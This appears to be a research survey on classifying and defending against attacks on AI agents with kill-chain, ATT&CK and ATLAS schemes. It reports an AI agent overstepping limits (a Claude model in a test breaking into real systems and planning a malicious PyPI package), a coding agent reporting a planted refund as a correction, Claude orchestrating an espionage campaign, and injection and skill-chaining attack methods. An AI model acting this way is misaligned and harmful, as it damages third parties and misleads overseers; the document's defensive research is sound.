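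ATLAS also rates each technique as Feasible, Demonstrated or Realized, which helps separate research ideas from methods that real attackers have used. For example, AI Agent Context Poisoning is Demonstrated, while Data Destruction via AI Agent Tool Invocation is Realized. The promptware survey doesn't make this distinction when it counts stages, so it counts a laboratory worm the same way as a real theft.

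Some ATLAS tactics have definitions that predate agents. MITRE defines Execution as running malicious code, but an agent can send a confidential file to an attacker without running any. The definition of Defense Evasion covers only avoiding AI-based security software, although ATLAS now includes techniques for hiding an attack from the user, such as editing the user's chat history. MITRE split this tactic in two in ATT&CK but has not yet done so in ATLAS.

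In July 2026, MITRE clarified in its technique descriptions how to classify malicious text that reaches an agent through a tool. If the text is on a website the attacker controls, the technique may be Drive-by Compromise. If the attacker planted it in a database or document store that the agent consults, it is AI Agent Tool Data Poisoning. If the tool itself is malicious and alters its own output, it is AI Agent Tool Poisoning. These rules should help analysts agree if they can find out who controlled the website, the data and the tool. A record of the agent's actions may not contain that information.

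### OWASP's list for agentic applications

OWASP, a nonprofit known for its lists of common software risks, published its top ten risks for agentic applications in December 2025. The list groups risks by category rather than by attack stage. The categories include Agent Goal Hijack, Tool Misuse and Exploitation, Memory and Context Poisoning, Insecure Inter-Agent Communication and Cascading Failures.

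These categories differ in kind. Goal hijacking is something an attacker does, insecure communication is a weakness in a system's design, and cascading failures are a way for harm to spread. The mix suits a developer checking a design for common problems, but is less useful for reconstructing an attack. ZombAI would fall under both Agent Goal Hijack and Memory and Context Poisoning, but those labels wouldn't show that the attacker poisoned the memory first and used it to send orders later. The list also has a category for Rogue Agents, but none of the three kill chains has a matching stage.

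### Would two analysts record the same attack alike?

ZombAI shows how much a record depends on the scheme. The promptware labels below come from the chain's designers. The others are one reasonable reading of the OpenClaw and ATLAS definitions:

| What happened | Promptware | OpenClaw | ATLAS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT read the attacker's page | Initial access | Initial access | Drive-by Compromise |
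| The text overrode its instructions | Privilege escalation | Context manipulation | LLM Prompt Injection |
| ChatGPT saved the text as a memory | Persistence | Context manipulation | AI Agent Context Poisoning: Memory |
| ChatGPT fetched new orders | Command and control | Execution | AI Agent |
| ChatGPT passed on the user's data | Actions on objective | Impact | Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation |

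The attack fits all three, though the OpenClaw chain doesn't distinguish influencing one conversation from influencing every later one. Fetching new orders could also count as more context manipulation, since the page contains the model's next instructions. The chain for security-testing agents can't describe the attack, because its first stage is the attacker running code, which Rehberger never needed to do.

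Each scheme fits the attacks its designers studied because they built it from those attacks. Applying it to attacks that appeared afterwards would be a better test. The decoy attack is one such test for the promptware chain, and it is already hard to fit into the definition of the first stage. The OpenClaw and security-testing chains each come from a narrow group of products, so their fit with those products is little evidence that they apply to other agents. ATLAS has the widest range and can absorb new attacks by adding techniques, but the right label for an attack can change as a result. MITRE (2026) has moved ATLAS to monthly releases, so analysts need to note which version they used.

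Nobody appears to have published a test of whether analysts agree when they record attacks on agents. In conventional security, vendors often gave nearly identical rules different ATT&CK labels, while trained annotators who followed a common procedure agreed fairly well. Analysts of agent attacks would probably agree on how the attacker got in and what harm resulted. They would be more likely to disagree about privilege escalation, persistence and lateral movement, where definitions differ most and the promptware survey's coding is least consistent.

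The 36 cases in that survey would make a good test set. Two groups could code them separately, using only the written definitions, and compare their results with each other and with the designers' table. If the groups often disagreed about persistence or lateral movement, the count of attacks with four or more stages would be unreliable. MITRE (2026) has mapped attacks on OpenClaw to ATLAS, so researchers could also compare how well analysts agree on those incidents using ATLAS and using the six-stage chain.

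## Does defending an AI agent stage by stage work?

Checks at several stages stop many injection attacks in tests, but they protect an agent less than you might expect from how many there are, because they often miss the same attacks and attackers can skip stages. Each added check may also block legitimate work. Some of the best results so far came from limiting the tools an agent can use, and this doesn't require a list of attack stages.

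### The case for it

*The Promptware Kill Chain* (Schneier, Brodt and colleagues, 2026) assumes that prompt injection will succeed. A language model reads its instructions and everyone else's text as a single sequence, and the paper argues that current technology can't fix this. It recommends that defenders break the chain at a later stage, for example by keeping an attacker's text out of the agent's memory or restricting the actions the agent may take.

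In a research paper also called *The Promptware Kill Chain*, Brodt, Feldman and colleagues (2026) list countermeasures for six of the seven stages. They rate how much each countermeasure reduces usability and how much work it takes to deploy and maintain. They ran no experiments, so the ratings are their judgment.

Other researchers have tested some of these measures. *Kill-Chain Canaries* (Wang, 2026) followed injected text through agents step by step. *DefenseComposer* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 defenses alone and in combination. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (Hashmi, Patel and Yin, 2026) analyzed about 460,000 attempts to hijack an email assistant.

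| Stage | Countermeasure | Test result |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | Scan incoming text for injected instructions | Defenses detected about half of the attempts on the email assistant (Hashmi and colleagues) |
| Privilege escalation | Train the model to resist, or mark untrusted text | Marking text did not reduce successful attacks on GPT-4o-mini (Wang) |
| Reconnaissance | None listed | None |
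| Persistence | Ask the user before saving a memory, or filter what the agent stores | A keyword filter on stored text failed with two models (Wang) |
| Command and control | Scan text the agent fetches | Not tested in these studies |
| Lateral movement | Give the agent only the tools it needs | Combined with marked text, this cut successful attacks from 13.3% to 0.4% (Chen and colleagues) |
| Actions on objective | Check each action against the user's request | Combined with cleaning of tool results, this stopped every attack, but the agent completed only half of its harmless tasks (Chen and colleagues) |

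The gap at reconnaissance matters little for now, since only one of the 36 attacks in the promptware survey used that stage. A bigger problem is that, by Brodt and colleagues' own ratings, measures that reliably prevent a stage, such as running the agent's actions in a sealed environment, also take away useful functions. Most other measures only make an attack less likely to succeed, so the benefit of using many of them depends on how their errors combine.

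### How the odds combine

Suppose an attack has to get past five checks, and each check catches half of all attacks. If the checks fail independently, about 3% of attacks (0.5⁵) get past all five. If one language model does all the checking and misses the same attacks every time, 50% get through.

False alarms add up differently. An attack gets through only if every check misses it, but one mistaken check is enough to interrupt a harmless task. If each check wrongly blocks 5% of harmless tasks, the totals are:

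| | Independent errors | Same errors every time |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks that get through | 3% | 50% |
| Harmless tasks blocked | 23% | 5% |

The same calculation appears in arguments for layering AI safety methods in general. In an example from *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025), ten safeguards that each fail 10% of the time would all fail only once in ten billion cases if their failures were independent.

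Real checks usually fall between the two extremes. For two checks that see the same input, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the formula:

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. If ρ is 0, the formula reduces to p₁p₂.

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured how often pieces of software that approve or block an agent's actions miss the same action. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the 560 actions they should have blocked. If the judges erred independently, both would have missed 1.1% of these actions, but both missed 5.2%, a correlation (ρ) of about 0.43 between their misses.

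Replacing one judge with 174 text-matching rules lowered the joint misses to 1.3%, close to the 1.4% expected if the two checks' misses were independent. On their own, the rules missed more (13.4%) than the judge did, but they missed different actions. Judges from different companies did little better together than judges from the same company. Adding a different kind of check may therefore help a defender more than repeating the same kind at another stage.

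Yang's results also reflect the problem with technique coverage. Adding a package of rules for cloud systems cut the rules' misses by a fifth, but the package caught nothing that three judges together had missed.

These results come from a fixed set of actions, with nobody trying to evade the checks. The rules missed 53% of the dangerous actions in the part of the set that covered cloud systems and other areas they weren't designed for. An attacker who knew the rules could presumably evade them even more often.

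Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attackers who adapted to each one, though on a small chatbot model rather than an agent. One safeguard, a separate model that screens prompts and answers, cut the attack success rate from 74% to 3%. Five of the other six made no measurable difference. A second attack method got past the screening model 19% of the time.

Together, the seven safeguards also blocked 83% of harmless prompts, compared with the 60% expected from their separate results. This may be because one safeguard can change the text passed to the next, so error rates measured separately may not apply to the full stack.

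### Agents give defenders fewer chances

The five-check example assumes that every attack goes through five stages. In the promptware survey, 14 of the 36 attacks had only two or three stages. An agent already holds the permissions the attacker wants. Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that an injected request for something the agent would normally do may not need a jailbreak.

Suppose that injection always succeeds, as the chain's designers advise defenders to assume, and that an independent check at each later stage catches half of the attacks:

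| Stages in the attack | Attacks in the survey | Later checks | Chance of getting through |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 11 | 2 | 25% |
| 4 | 13 | 3 | 12.5% |
| 5 | 9 | 4 | 6.3% |

The 36 attacks have an average 18% chance of getting through, almost six times as high as in the five-check example. Attackers can also try again. Even at 3% per attempt, someone who sends twenty emails has a 47% chance that at least one works, if the attempts are independent.

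Defenders may have little time to react. In Wang's tests, GPT-4o-mini usually carried out the injected instruction in the step after reading it. DeepSeek Chat sometimes finished the user's task first and acted on the injection up to 12 steps later, so a monitor that checked only the next step would have missed it.

Even a defender who knows an attack is under way may not know which action to block. In *Blocking at the Boundary* (2026), researchers planted injections in the work of two commercial coding agents, Claude Code and Codex. In one scenario, an agent had two legitimate refunds to process for a shop. It checked a planted claim against real company records, accepted it, and paid a third refund of $3,612.59. Its report listed the payment as a correction.

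### Attacks made of harmless-looking steps

Two studies suggest that extra steps in an attack can help the attacker if each step looks harmless. This runs against the kill-chain argument, in which every extra step gives the defender another chance to stop the attack.

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025) builds attacks from sequences of two to six tool calls in which only the last call does harm. In one example, three requests that each sound like routine tidying destroy the only copy of a document. The software plans a sequence, checks that it works, and writes a conversation in which the agent has already made the earlier calls. The agent under test receives this conversation as its history, and the attacker has up to three tries to persuade it to make the last call.

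Across 483 cases and eight models, the attacks succeeded 91.2% of the time on average. This figure overstates the effect of chaining, because the agents would often have complied without the earlier steps. On a subset of 390 cases, the attack succeeded 95.1% of the time with those steps and 72.8% without them. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged whether they had worked.

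A harder test used real file and browser tools, and the attacker couldn't see the data in advance. Attacks with a prepared sequence succeeded 35.5% of the time, compared with 12.5% for attacks without one, but the test covered only 32 tasks.

None of the tested defenses reliably stopped the attacks. In one, GPT-4.1 was instructed to weigh harms and benefits over the whole conversation before each action. This lowered the attack success rate on the first try from 87% to 59%, but after two more tries the rate was back at 87%. The most durable defense, which gave the agent safety guidelines drawn from earlier attacks, still let 78% of attacks succeed.

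In STAC, the attacker talks to the agent as its user, for example through a stolen account. In *Chaining Skills to Hijack LLM Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026), the attacker has less access and can only publish skills, like the ones that extend OpenClaw. One skill has the agent write a progress note that includes a false claim that the user has approved some further action. A later skill has the agent act on that note.

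The attack worked in 512 of 690 attempts (74.2%) across six models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5. The variations on GPT-5.4 show how much the approach matters:

| Version of the attack | Success on GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| Several skills, note claims approval | 84.3% |
| Several skills, note says the action is not authorized | 27.0% |
| All instructions in one skill | 17.4% |
| One skill that asks for the action outright | 3.5% |

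Adding more skills didn't consistently help the attacker, so length alone doesn't explain the result. The single-skill version also had no saved note, which makes it hard to separate the effect of splitting up the instructions from the effect of the note.

Dong and colleagues also prove a limit on any check that uses only the note. If the note reads the same whether or not the user allowed the action, the check has to treat both cases alike. If it lets the action through with probability f, it wrongly allows a forbidden action with probability f and wrongly blocks a permitted one with probability 1 − f. The two error rates add up to 1 however strict the check is. To do better, the check needs information outside the note, such as the user's original request.

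Telling the agent to consult that request is not enough to stop the attacks. When the researchers instructed GPT-5.4 to check files written under a skill against that request, 59.1% of the attacks still succeeded. With the same instruction, the agent's work passed only 56.3% of quality tests on tasks without an attack, down from 86.7%.

A separate monitor could look at the whole run. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that most rule-based guards for agents judge only the current tool call. *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe* (2026) cites a test in which general rules about whole runs flagged 71.8% of the STAC attacks, but also 29.3% of harmless runs from another test set. At those rates, if one run in a hundred were an attack, the rules would raise about 40 false alarms for every attack they caught.

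### Where injected instructions stop

*ChainWatch* (2026), the closest counterpart to HOLMES for agents, proposes a detector that assigns an agent's tool calls to kill-chain stages. It evaluates the detector's rules by tracing published attacks through them on paper, so it reports no detection rate or false-alarm count.

Wang's experiments provide actual measurements. Each injected text contained a unique code, and software recorded whether the code reached an agent, entered its memory, passed to a second agent, and appeared in an outgoing message. In one test, the first agent summarized a poisoned web page and the second worked from the summary:

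| Model | Runs in which the code survived the summary | Runs in which the second agent sent it out |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| GPT-5-mini | 3 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 40 |

In every run, the outcome depended on whether the injected text survived the summary. When it did, no later stage stopped the attack, so those stages added no protection in this test.

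The results also depended on how the text arrived. DeepSeek Chat ignored the injected instructions in all 24 runs when they were already in its memory, but followed them in all 8 runs when they came from a tool. Wang also tested three defenses at different points, separately and together. None stopped any attack on GPT-4o-mini or DeepSeek Chat when the text came from a tool or a web page. One defense, for example, checked the agent's outgoing queries, but the attack arrived in the results. The samples were small, but the attacks were blunt and should have been easy to stop.

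The attempts that Hashmi and colleagues analyzed come from LLMail-Inject, a public contest in which people tried to make an email assistant send a message of their choosing. The attempts ended as follows:

| Outcome | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| The assistant never retrieved the email | 1.8% |
| A defense detected it | 49.7% |
| It got past the defenses, but the assistant did not send anything | 46.8% |
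| The assistant sent something with the wrong recipient or content | 1.0% |
| Full success | 0.7% |

These results support using several barriers. Detection stopped about half of the attempts, and the assistant acted on almost none of the rest. But the 0.7% that succeeded was still about 3,300 attacks, and contestants could adjust their emails after each failure.

Hashmi and colleagues also conclude that late stages are easier to predict than early ones. They trained detectors on the contest's first phase and tested them on the second. The F1 score was 0.94 for predicting whether a message would go to the attacker's chosen address, but 0.05 for predicting whether an undetected email would make the assistant act.

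However, F1 tends to be high when the outcome is common, and most messages the assistant sent went to the chosen address. AUC doesn't depend on how common the outcome is, and guessing scores 0.5. The late prediction had an AUC of 0.63 and the earlier one 0.70, so the contest doesn't show that late stages are easier to predict. A check that compares the actual recipient with the user's request might still work well, but finding out would require a different test.

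The study offers clearer evidence on false alarms. A detector trained on two sets of attack data flagged 65.2% of harmless texts containing suspicious-looking phrases. After the researchers added such texts to its training data, it flagged 0.6%, and its F1 score on one of the attack sets fell slightly, from 0.77 to 0.73.

### Limiting permissions and controlling data flow

Some defenses, such as withholding risky combinations of permissions, work without identifying the attacker's stage. The programmer Simon Willison calls one combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An agent that can't communicate externally can't send stolen files to an attacker, even if a prompt injection succeeds. But an email assistant needs all three to do its job, so its owner would have to give up some functions or approve outgoing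 messages by hand.

Another approach is to keep untrusted text from steering the agent's actions. CaMeL, a system from Google researchers, plans the agent's actions from the user's request alone and treats everything the agent reads later as data. MELON runs the agent a second time without the user's request. If the agent still makes the same tool call, the call probably came from injected text.

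Chen and colleagues compared these systems with stacks of ordinary defenses on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, banking, travel and messaging tasks. The agent ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash:

| Defense | Harmless tasks completed | Attacks that succeeded | Attacked runs with any change to outside data | Text processed, relative to no defense |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.0% | 13.3% | 53.9% | 1× |
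| Marked text and restricted tools | 77.5% | 0.4% | 47.9% | 0.60× |
| MELON | 50.0% | 0% | 0% | 1.32× |
| CaMeL | 30.0% | 0% | 0% | 4.86× |
| Stack of four defenses | 5.0% | 0% | 0% | 3.1× |

Restricting the agent's tools and marking untrusted text gave nearly as much protection as the heavier defenses, and only slightly reduced the number of tasks completed. Of the defenses compared, tool restriction is the closest to withholding permissions, though it hides tools that a task doesn't need rather than permanently ruling out dangerous combinations. It can't help when the attacker misuses a tool that the task requires.

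The fourth column counts legitimate changes as well as harmful ones, so the zeros for the last three defenses mean that the agent didn't send a message, make a payment or edit a file in any attacked run. These defenses stopped the attacks partly by keeping the agent from doing its legitimate work.

The stack of four defenses marked untrusted text, cleaned tool results in two ways, and checked the agent's actions. With this stack, the agent failed 38 of 40 harmless tasks, and in 30 of those failures the defenses interfered with each other. In a related test, one defense added a marker to a file's ID number, and the agent then asked for a file that didn't exist.

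Chen and colleagues recovered some of this loss by keeping information that the cleaning step had been removing. The stack then completed 35% of harmless tasks and still stopped every attack.

They then designed attacks for particular stacks. These succeeded in 8% of runs against the stack of four defenses and in 8% against the stack of marked text and restricted tools. The extra layers had removed most of the agent's usefulness without making it safer against a prepared attacker. An automated search also found ways past both stacks, often by hiding the attacker's goal in ordinary data such as billing details. CaMeL, which separates planning from data, may not stop this either, since Brodt and colleagues note that injected text can still affect the details of an action when the plan is fixed.

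The defense may become less worthwhile as models improve. When Chen and colleagues switched to the newer DeepSeek V4 Pro, only 0.8% of the original attacks succeeded with no defense. A defense that halves the number of completed tasks is hard to justify against attacks that rarely work. However, the researchers didn't repeat the tailored attacks on that model.

Controlling the flow of untrusted text also wouldn't stop STAC, because the attacker gives instructions as the trusted user. Malicious skills are a borderline case, since the user installed them as instructions. Limiting permissions still helps in both cases, because an agent that can't delete files can't destroy a document, regardless of where the instruction came from.

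### Logs and incident response

A map of stages is more useful for finding out what an attack did. In one of Wang's scenarios, a compromised agent sends its supervisor the requested report, then a second message to the attacker. A monitor that checks only whether the report arrived would record a success. Wang's software compared the words in each outgoing message with everything the agent had read earlier, and correctly traced the injected text in all 22 compromised runs. The injected text was plain, and it might be harder to trace if an agent paraphrased it.

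Investigators can also use the list of stages to decide where to look next. If an agent leaked data, they need to check whether the malicious instructions are still in its memory, whether it fetches new instructions from somewhere, and whether it passed any on to other agents. In the ZombAI attack, taking down the original web page would have left the malicious memory in place.

Defenders deciding where to put logs and checks may do better to map the stages of the agent's own workflow than those of an attack. *Taming OpenClaw* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) arranges defenses by five such stages: initialization, input, inference, decision and execution. An attacker can skip persistence or lateral movement, but any harmful action the agent takes must go through decision and execution. A log of those two stages, kept where the agent can't edit it, would therefore cover short attacks as well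 as long ones.

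## Do stage labels show how dangerous an attack is when an AI carries it out?

ATT&CK's categories fit most of what happens when an attacker uses an AI agent as a tool, but they are less useful for judging how dangerous the attacker is. In a study of accounts that Anthropic banned, the number of techniques an attacker used AI for had little to do with the attacker's risk score. The kind of technique was more informative, because attackers who used AI inside a victim's network scored higher on average. But Anthropic also designed the score, and the score may partly measure the same thing as the labels.

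### How Anthropic scored 832 accounts

Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, choosing accounts with enough detail to label. They summarized what each user had done with Claude, identified the techniques, and matched them to version 18 of ATT&CK, the last version before MITRE split the Defense Evasion tactic in two. The resulting 13,873 observations covered 482 techniques and sub-techniques and all 14 tactics in that version. Every observation fit an existing category, but activity without a category may never have been recorded as an observation.

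The researchers then gave each account a score from 0 to 100, made up of three parts:

| Part | Points | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0–35 | Clear harmful intent, technical skill, warning signs from threat intelligence, attempts to evade detection |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | A model that can do much to enable the harm, and an interface that allows automation, such as Claude Code |
| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential consequences, judged by investigators and by software that flags harmful use |

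Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so a zero for any of them makes the total zero. That makes sense for predicting whether an attack will succeed, since an attack missing one of the three usually fails. Guru and colleagues add the three instead, because they wanted to know which cases deserve attention.

One of their examples is an inexperienced user who experiments with a coding agent and accidentally produces an exploit that could spread by itself. Suppose this account gets 0 points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and 20 for impact. Multiplying gives 0, and adding gives 50. Another example is someone who openly intends harm and has built working malware, but has no known victim. A multiplied score could stay at zero until the malware hurt somebody. (HOLMES avoids this problem by scoring an empty stage 1 instead of 0.)

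Because the score is a sum, very different people can get the same total. The careless beginner and the malware author might both score 50, although a defender would want to treat them differently. Guru and colleagues say the score measures how concerning a case is and does not predict whether an attack will work.

### Counting techniques

The correlation between the number of techniques and the risk score was 0.27, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, so the number of techniques explains only about 7% of the variation in scores. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Guru and colleagues say that five years ago, using that many techniques might have suggested a mature, well-resourced group, which is no longer a safe assumption when a model can supply the missing skills.

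The median count also stayed at 16 techniques during the year, even though the share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second. The mix of techniques did change. Attackers asked for more help with finding user accounts on a network (up 8.9%) and automating data theft (up 6.2%), and for less help with phishing (down 8.6%) and with developing malware and other capabilities (down 12%). The researchers acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise in risk. More capable models might also explain some of it, because the risk score depends partly on how much the model can help.

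Counting labels gives routine and important techniques equal weight, as it does when measuring technique coverage for security products. Most attackers in the study used AI to write malware or disguise code, and an account could receive many labels for this without connecting to a victim's network.

### The operation that scored 100

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's name for the group behind the September 2025 espionage campaign that used Claude Code. The Hacker News' *Automated Cyber Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that some of the attempted break-ins succeeded. The group received the maximum risk score of 100, but it used 30 techniques across 13 tactics, and dozens of medium-risk actors had similar counts. Several low-risk actors used more than 30 techniques.

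Guru and colleagues think the difference lay in how the group used the model. It ran Claude Code on Kali Linux, a version of Linux made for security testing, and connected it to open-source attack tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to give models access to outside software. The operation then went roughly as follows:

1. Claude scanned dozens of services that the targets exposed to the internet.
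2. It exploited a flaw in a public web server that let it relay commands into the victim's internal cloud network.
3. It collected login keys and access tokens there, and used them to reach other systems.
4. It explored internal databases and administration pages, and changed its approach when it met systems it hadn't expected.
5. It gathered and compressed tens of thousands of internal records.
6. A human operator directed the final download.

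People set the goals and kept control of the most important decision, while Claude chose and executed most of the steps in between. The law firm Paul, Weiss puts Claude's share of the operation at 80 to 90% in *Anthropic disrupts first documented case of large scale AI orchestrated cyberattack*. The attackers had persuaded Claude that it was running defensive tests for a security company.

Guru and colleagues use the term "orchestration" for an AI linking the stages of an attack and deciding what to do next. ATT&CK had no entry for this at the time of the study, so a list of the techniques used in an attack would look the same if a person had typed every command.

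MITRE's *Anthropic AI-orchestrated Campaign* lists 26 techniques and sub-techniques. The descriptions mention automation several times, but the labels hardly reflect it. Under Automated Collection, MITRE notes that Claude Code gathered and processed large volumes of data without human direction. A simple script that copies every PDF on a computer could also earn that label. The servers that coordinated the attack tools and tracked progress between sessions appear under Compromise Infrastructure, which covers only how an attacker gets servers.

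Orchestration is a less certain explanation for the score. An account reaches 100 only with full marks on all three parts, and GTG-1002 had broken into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. A group that chose each step itself but hit the same targets could presumably also get full marks for impact. Using an agent did not set GTG-1002 apart, since 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code.

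One case can't separate the effect of orchestration from that of the targets. The researchers could test their explanation by recording how many steps Claude took between human instructions in each of the 832 accounts. If orchestration matters as much as they think, this number should predict harm better than the number of techniques, including among attackers with similar targets.

### Which stages went with higher scores

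Some individual labels were informative, although the count was nearly useless. Only 54 of the 832 actors used AI for lateral movement between machines. Their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for all actors. Guru and colleagues found no other technique that predicted risk as well.

Several other techniques were three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors as in the whole group. They include copying passwords out of the operating system, compressing stolen data, and installing web shells, which are small programs that let an intruder control a web server remotely. Attackers do all of these after getting in.

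Common techniques were much less informative about risk. About 84% of the actors used AI for defense evasion and 67% to develop malware. The highest-risk actors used common tactics such as evasion about as often as the lowest-risk actors did, and the same was true of targeted phishing emails and trying stolen passwords on other accounts. Attackers may never use the code they ask a model to disguise, but by the time they ask for help inside a network, they have usually found a victim.

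Even so, a defender couldn't rely on lateral movement alone to find dangerous attackers. At least a third of the 832 accounts, or about 280, rated medium risk or higher, so even if all 54 accounts labeled with lateral movement were among them, the label would identify fewer than one in five. Some of the other results rest on very few accounts. For example, Remote Services, the technique of controlling other machines through standard tools such as SSH, was one of the techniques three to five times as common among the highest-risk actors, but fewer than 12 actors used AI for it.

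Analysts also have to apply the lateral movement label consistently, and they didn't for GTG-1002, the best-known case. Guru and colleagues say the actor used stolen credentials to move laterally through the victim's cloud systems, and they list two lateral movement techniques, SSH and the exploitation of remote services. MITRE mentions lateral movement in its introduction to the campaign, but none of its 26 labels belongs to that tactic. It records the use of stolen credentials on internal systems as Valid Accounts, which belongs to other ATT&CK tactics, such as Initial Access and Persistence. Both readings are defensible, but an analyst who looked only at MITRE's labels wouldn't see that the highest-scoring actor had used lateral movement, the strongest warning sign in Anthropic's data.

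### How much the score can prove

A high score is supposed to show that an actor is dangerous. The score is a fair test of whether labels predict danger only if it measures danger independently of the labels. That's doubtful, because the researchers took both from records of the same activity. If Anthropic's software flags requests to steal passwords as especially harmful, accounts labeled for password theft will tend to score higher whatever happens to the victims.

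The study adds to this doubt by stating that lateral movement, password theft and web shells carry "the highest per-actor risk weight in our scoring". If this means that using these techniques adds points to an account's score, then the scoring method partly produces the finding that they go with high scores. But it may only mean that the accounts using them had higher average scores.

Guru and colleagues checked one possible source of circularity. The threat score includes a grade for each actor's technical skill, which Claude assigned based on the actor's prompts and use of tools. When the researchers removed this grade, the ranking of all 832 actors barely changed (rank correlation 0.96), and the top six stayed in the same order. The grade also correlated only weakly (0.28) with the rest of the score. The high scores therefore don't depend on Claude's opinion of who is skilled. But the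 researchers kept the impact ratings in the score, and these seem more likely to overlap with the labels.

Not every weighting built into the score shows up in its results, though. Agentic coding tools earn more points than the chat interface, but accounts that used only one or the other had risk profiles that were statistically indistinguishable.

Anthropic had already judged all 832 accounts to be malicious, so the weak correlation shows only that counting techniques is a poor way to rank attackers against each other. Counting might still help distinguish attackers from ordinary users. The task of HOLMES and RapSheet is closer to this, so the study is not evidence against them. The study also counted techniques without regard to their order, which RapSheet uses.

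Anthropic also sees only what people ask its own model to do. Someone might write malware with Claude and then move through a network by hand or with another company's model. That person's account would have no label for lateral movement, even though the attack included it. The low figure of 54 therefore shows how rarely attackers asked Claude for help with lateral movement, not how rarely they moved between machines. The data also leave out attackers who avoided detection.

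A company under attack can record commands on its own computers but usually can't tell whether a person or a model chose them. A label that predicts risk in Anthropic's records may therefore not predict it in the company's alerts, where lateral movement would get the same label whether a person or a model carried it out.

Verizon included some of the findings in its 2026 report on data breaches. Guru and colleagues gave Verizon 11 months of the data and added a twelfth month for their own study. Because both publications use data from the same accounts, Verizon's report doesn't independently confirm the findings. A better test would use another AI company's banned accounts and have investigators rate the harm to victims without seeing the technique labels.

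### Should ATT&CK have an entry for orchestration?

Guru and colleagues want MITRE to add categories for cases where an AI chains techniques together, picks targets or makes decisions on its own. These categories would cut across the existing tactics. In June 2026 they said they were discussing possible changes to ATT&CK with MITRE.

ATT&CK's current labels don't record an attack's speed or scale, which affect how much harm it does and how long defenders have to respond. But ATT&CK describes what attackers do, whatever tools they use, which is a good reason not to duplicate every technique with an AI version. *MITRE has released the scheduled ATT&CK Matrix v19 update* (2026), from the security company Positive Technologies, explains MITRE's approach this way and adds that AI makes attacks faster and cheaper but leaves the underlying actions the same. For example, the countermeasures for a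 stolen password don't depend on who stole it.

MITRE has added other entries about AI. Its April 2026 release included the GTG-1002 campaign, and ATT&CK now has a technique called *Query Public AI Services*, for attackers who use a chatbot to research people and organizations. Its October release added AI-focused techniques and a campaign about an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Rees, in *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*, marks the new entries, which include Direct Prompt Injection and Indirect Prompt Injection, both under the tactic Execution. Neither fills the gap that Guru and colleagues identified, because both are about manipulating a model. MITRE's summary of the release mentions no new category for attacks that an AI directs, and MITRE doesn't appear to have adopted the proposal.

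A new category would probably help AI companies more than their customers. In *Detection of Query Public AI Services* (2026), MITRE warns that much of the querying happens where the target organization can't see it, and suggests looking for related stages such as Initial Access instead. Orchestration is also hard for the target to see, because the attacker and the model communicate through the attacker's computer and the AI company's servers. Anthropic can observe these exchanges on its own servers, and is developing ways to detect long autonomous runs and decisions by the model to move to a new target. With a shared label, AI companies could compare such cases and warn each other.

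The victim would have to infer AI orchestration from its effects, such as commands that follow each other faster than a person could type them, or similar intrusions at many organizations at once. Neither sign is conclusive, because human attackers use scripts too. An ATT&CK label could record AI orchestration after an investigation, but a detection rule would still need something to look for on the victim's network.

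## Can attack stages describe an agent that misbehaves without being hacked?

Attack stages can describe what a misaligned agent does to someone else's network, because its actions there look much like any other intruder's. The stages are less useful to the company that runs the agent. In the best-documented incidents, the company had given the agent a hacking task, so the agent used similar techniques before and after it started misbehaving. Other misconduct may take only one or two actions, too few to divide into stages.

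Taxonomies like ATT&CK and the Cyber Kill Chain assume that an adversary is pursuing a goal, starts outside the system, and progresses through several steps without the system owner's authorization. A misaligned agent can violate all of these assumptions. It starts inside with valid access, it may have no plan, and its operator may have asked for the kind of action that causes the harm.

### The PyPI incident

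In the summer of 2026, Anthropic found four incidents in which its Claude models had broken into real organizations' systems during cybersecurity tests. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) examines them. Each test was a capture-the-flag exercise, in which the model has to break into a target machine and retrieve secret information called the flag. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the test environment connected to the internet. The prompts also didn't say which systems the models were allowed to attack.

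The incident that concerns Anthropic most involved Claude Mythos 5. In the exercise files, the agent found a document with instructions for a fictional company's employees to install a particular Python package. No package of that name existed on PyPI, the public repository from which most Python software is installed. The agent planned to publish a malicious package under that name and wait for the target to install it. Anthropic thinks this may have been the intended solution, but on the real PyPI it was an attack on anyone who installed the package.

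The run took 1,881 actions. Anthropic didn't map them to ATT&CK, so the labels below are one reasonable reading of MITRE's definitions:

| Actions | What the agent did | Technique | Tactic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Reached the internet with credentials it found in the exercise | Unsecured Credentials | Credential Access |
| 60–69 | Decided to publish a malicious package | None | None |
| 85–560 | Tried to get an email address for a PyPI account, then a phone number, then money to pay for the number | Establish Accounts | Resource Development |
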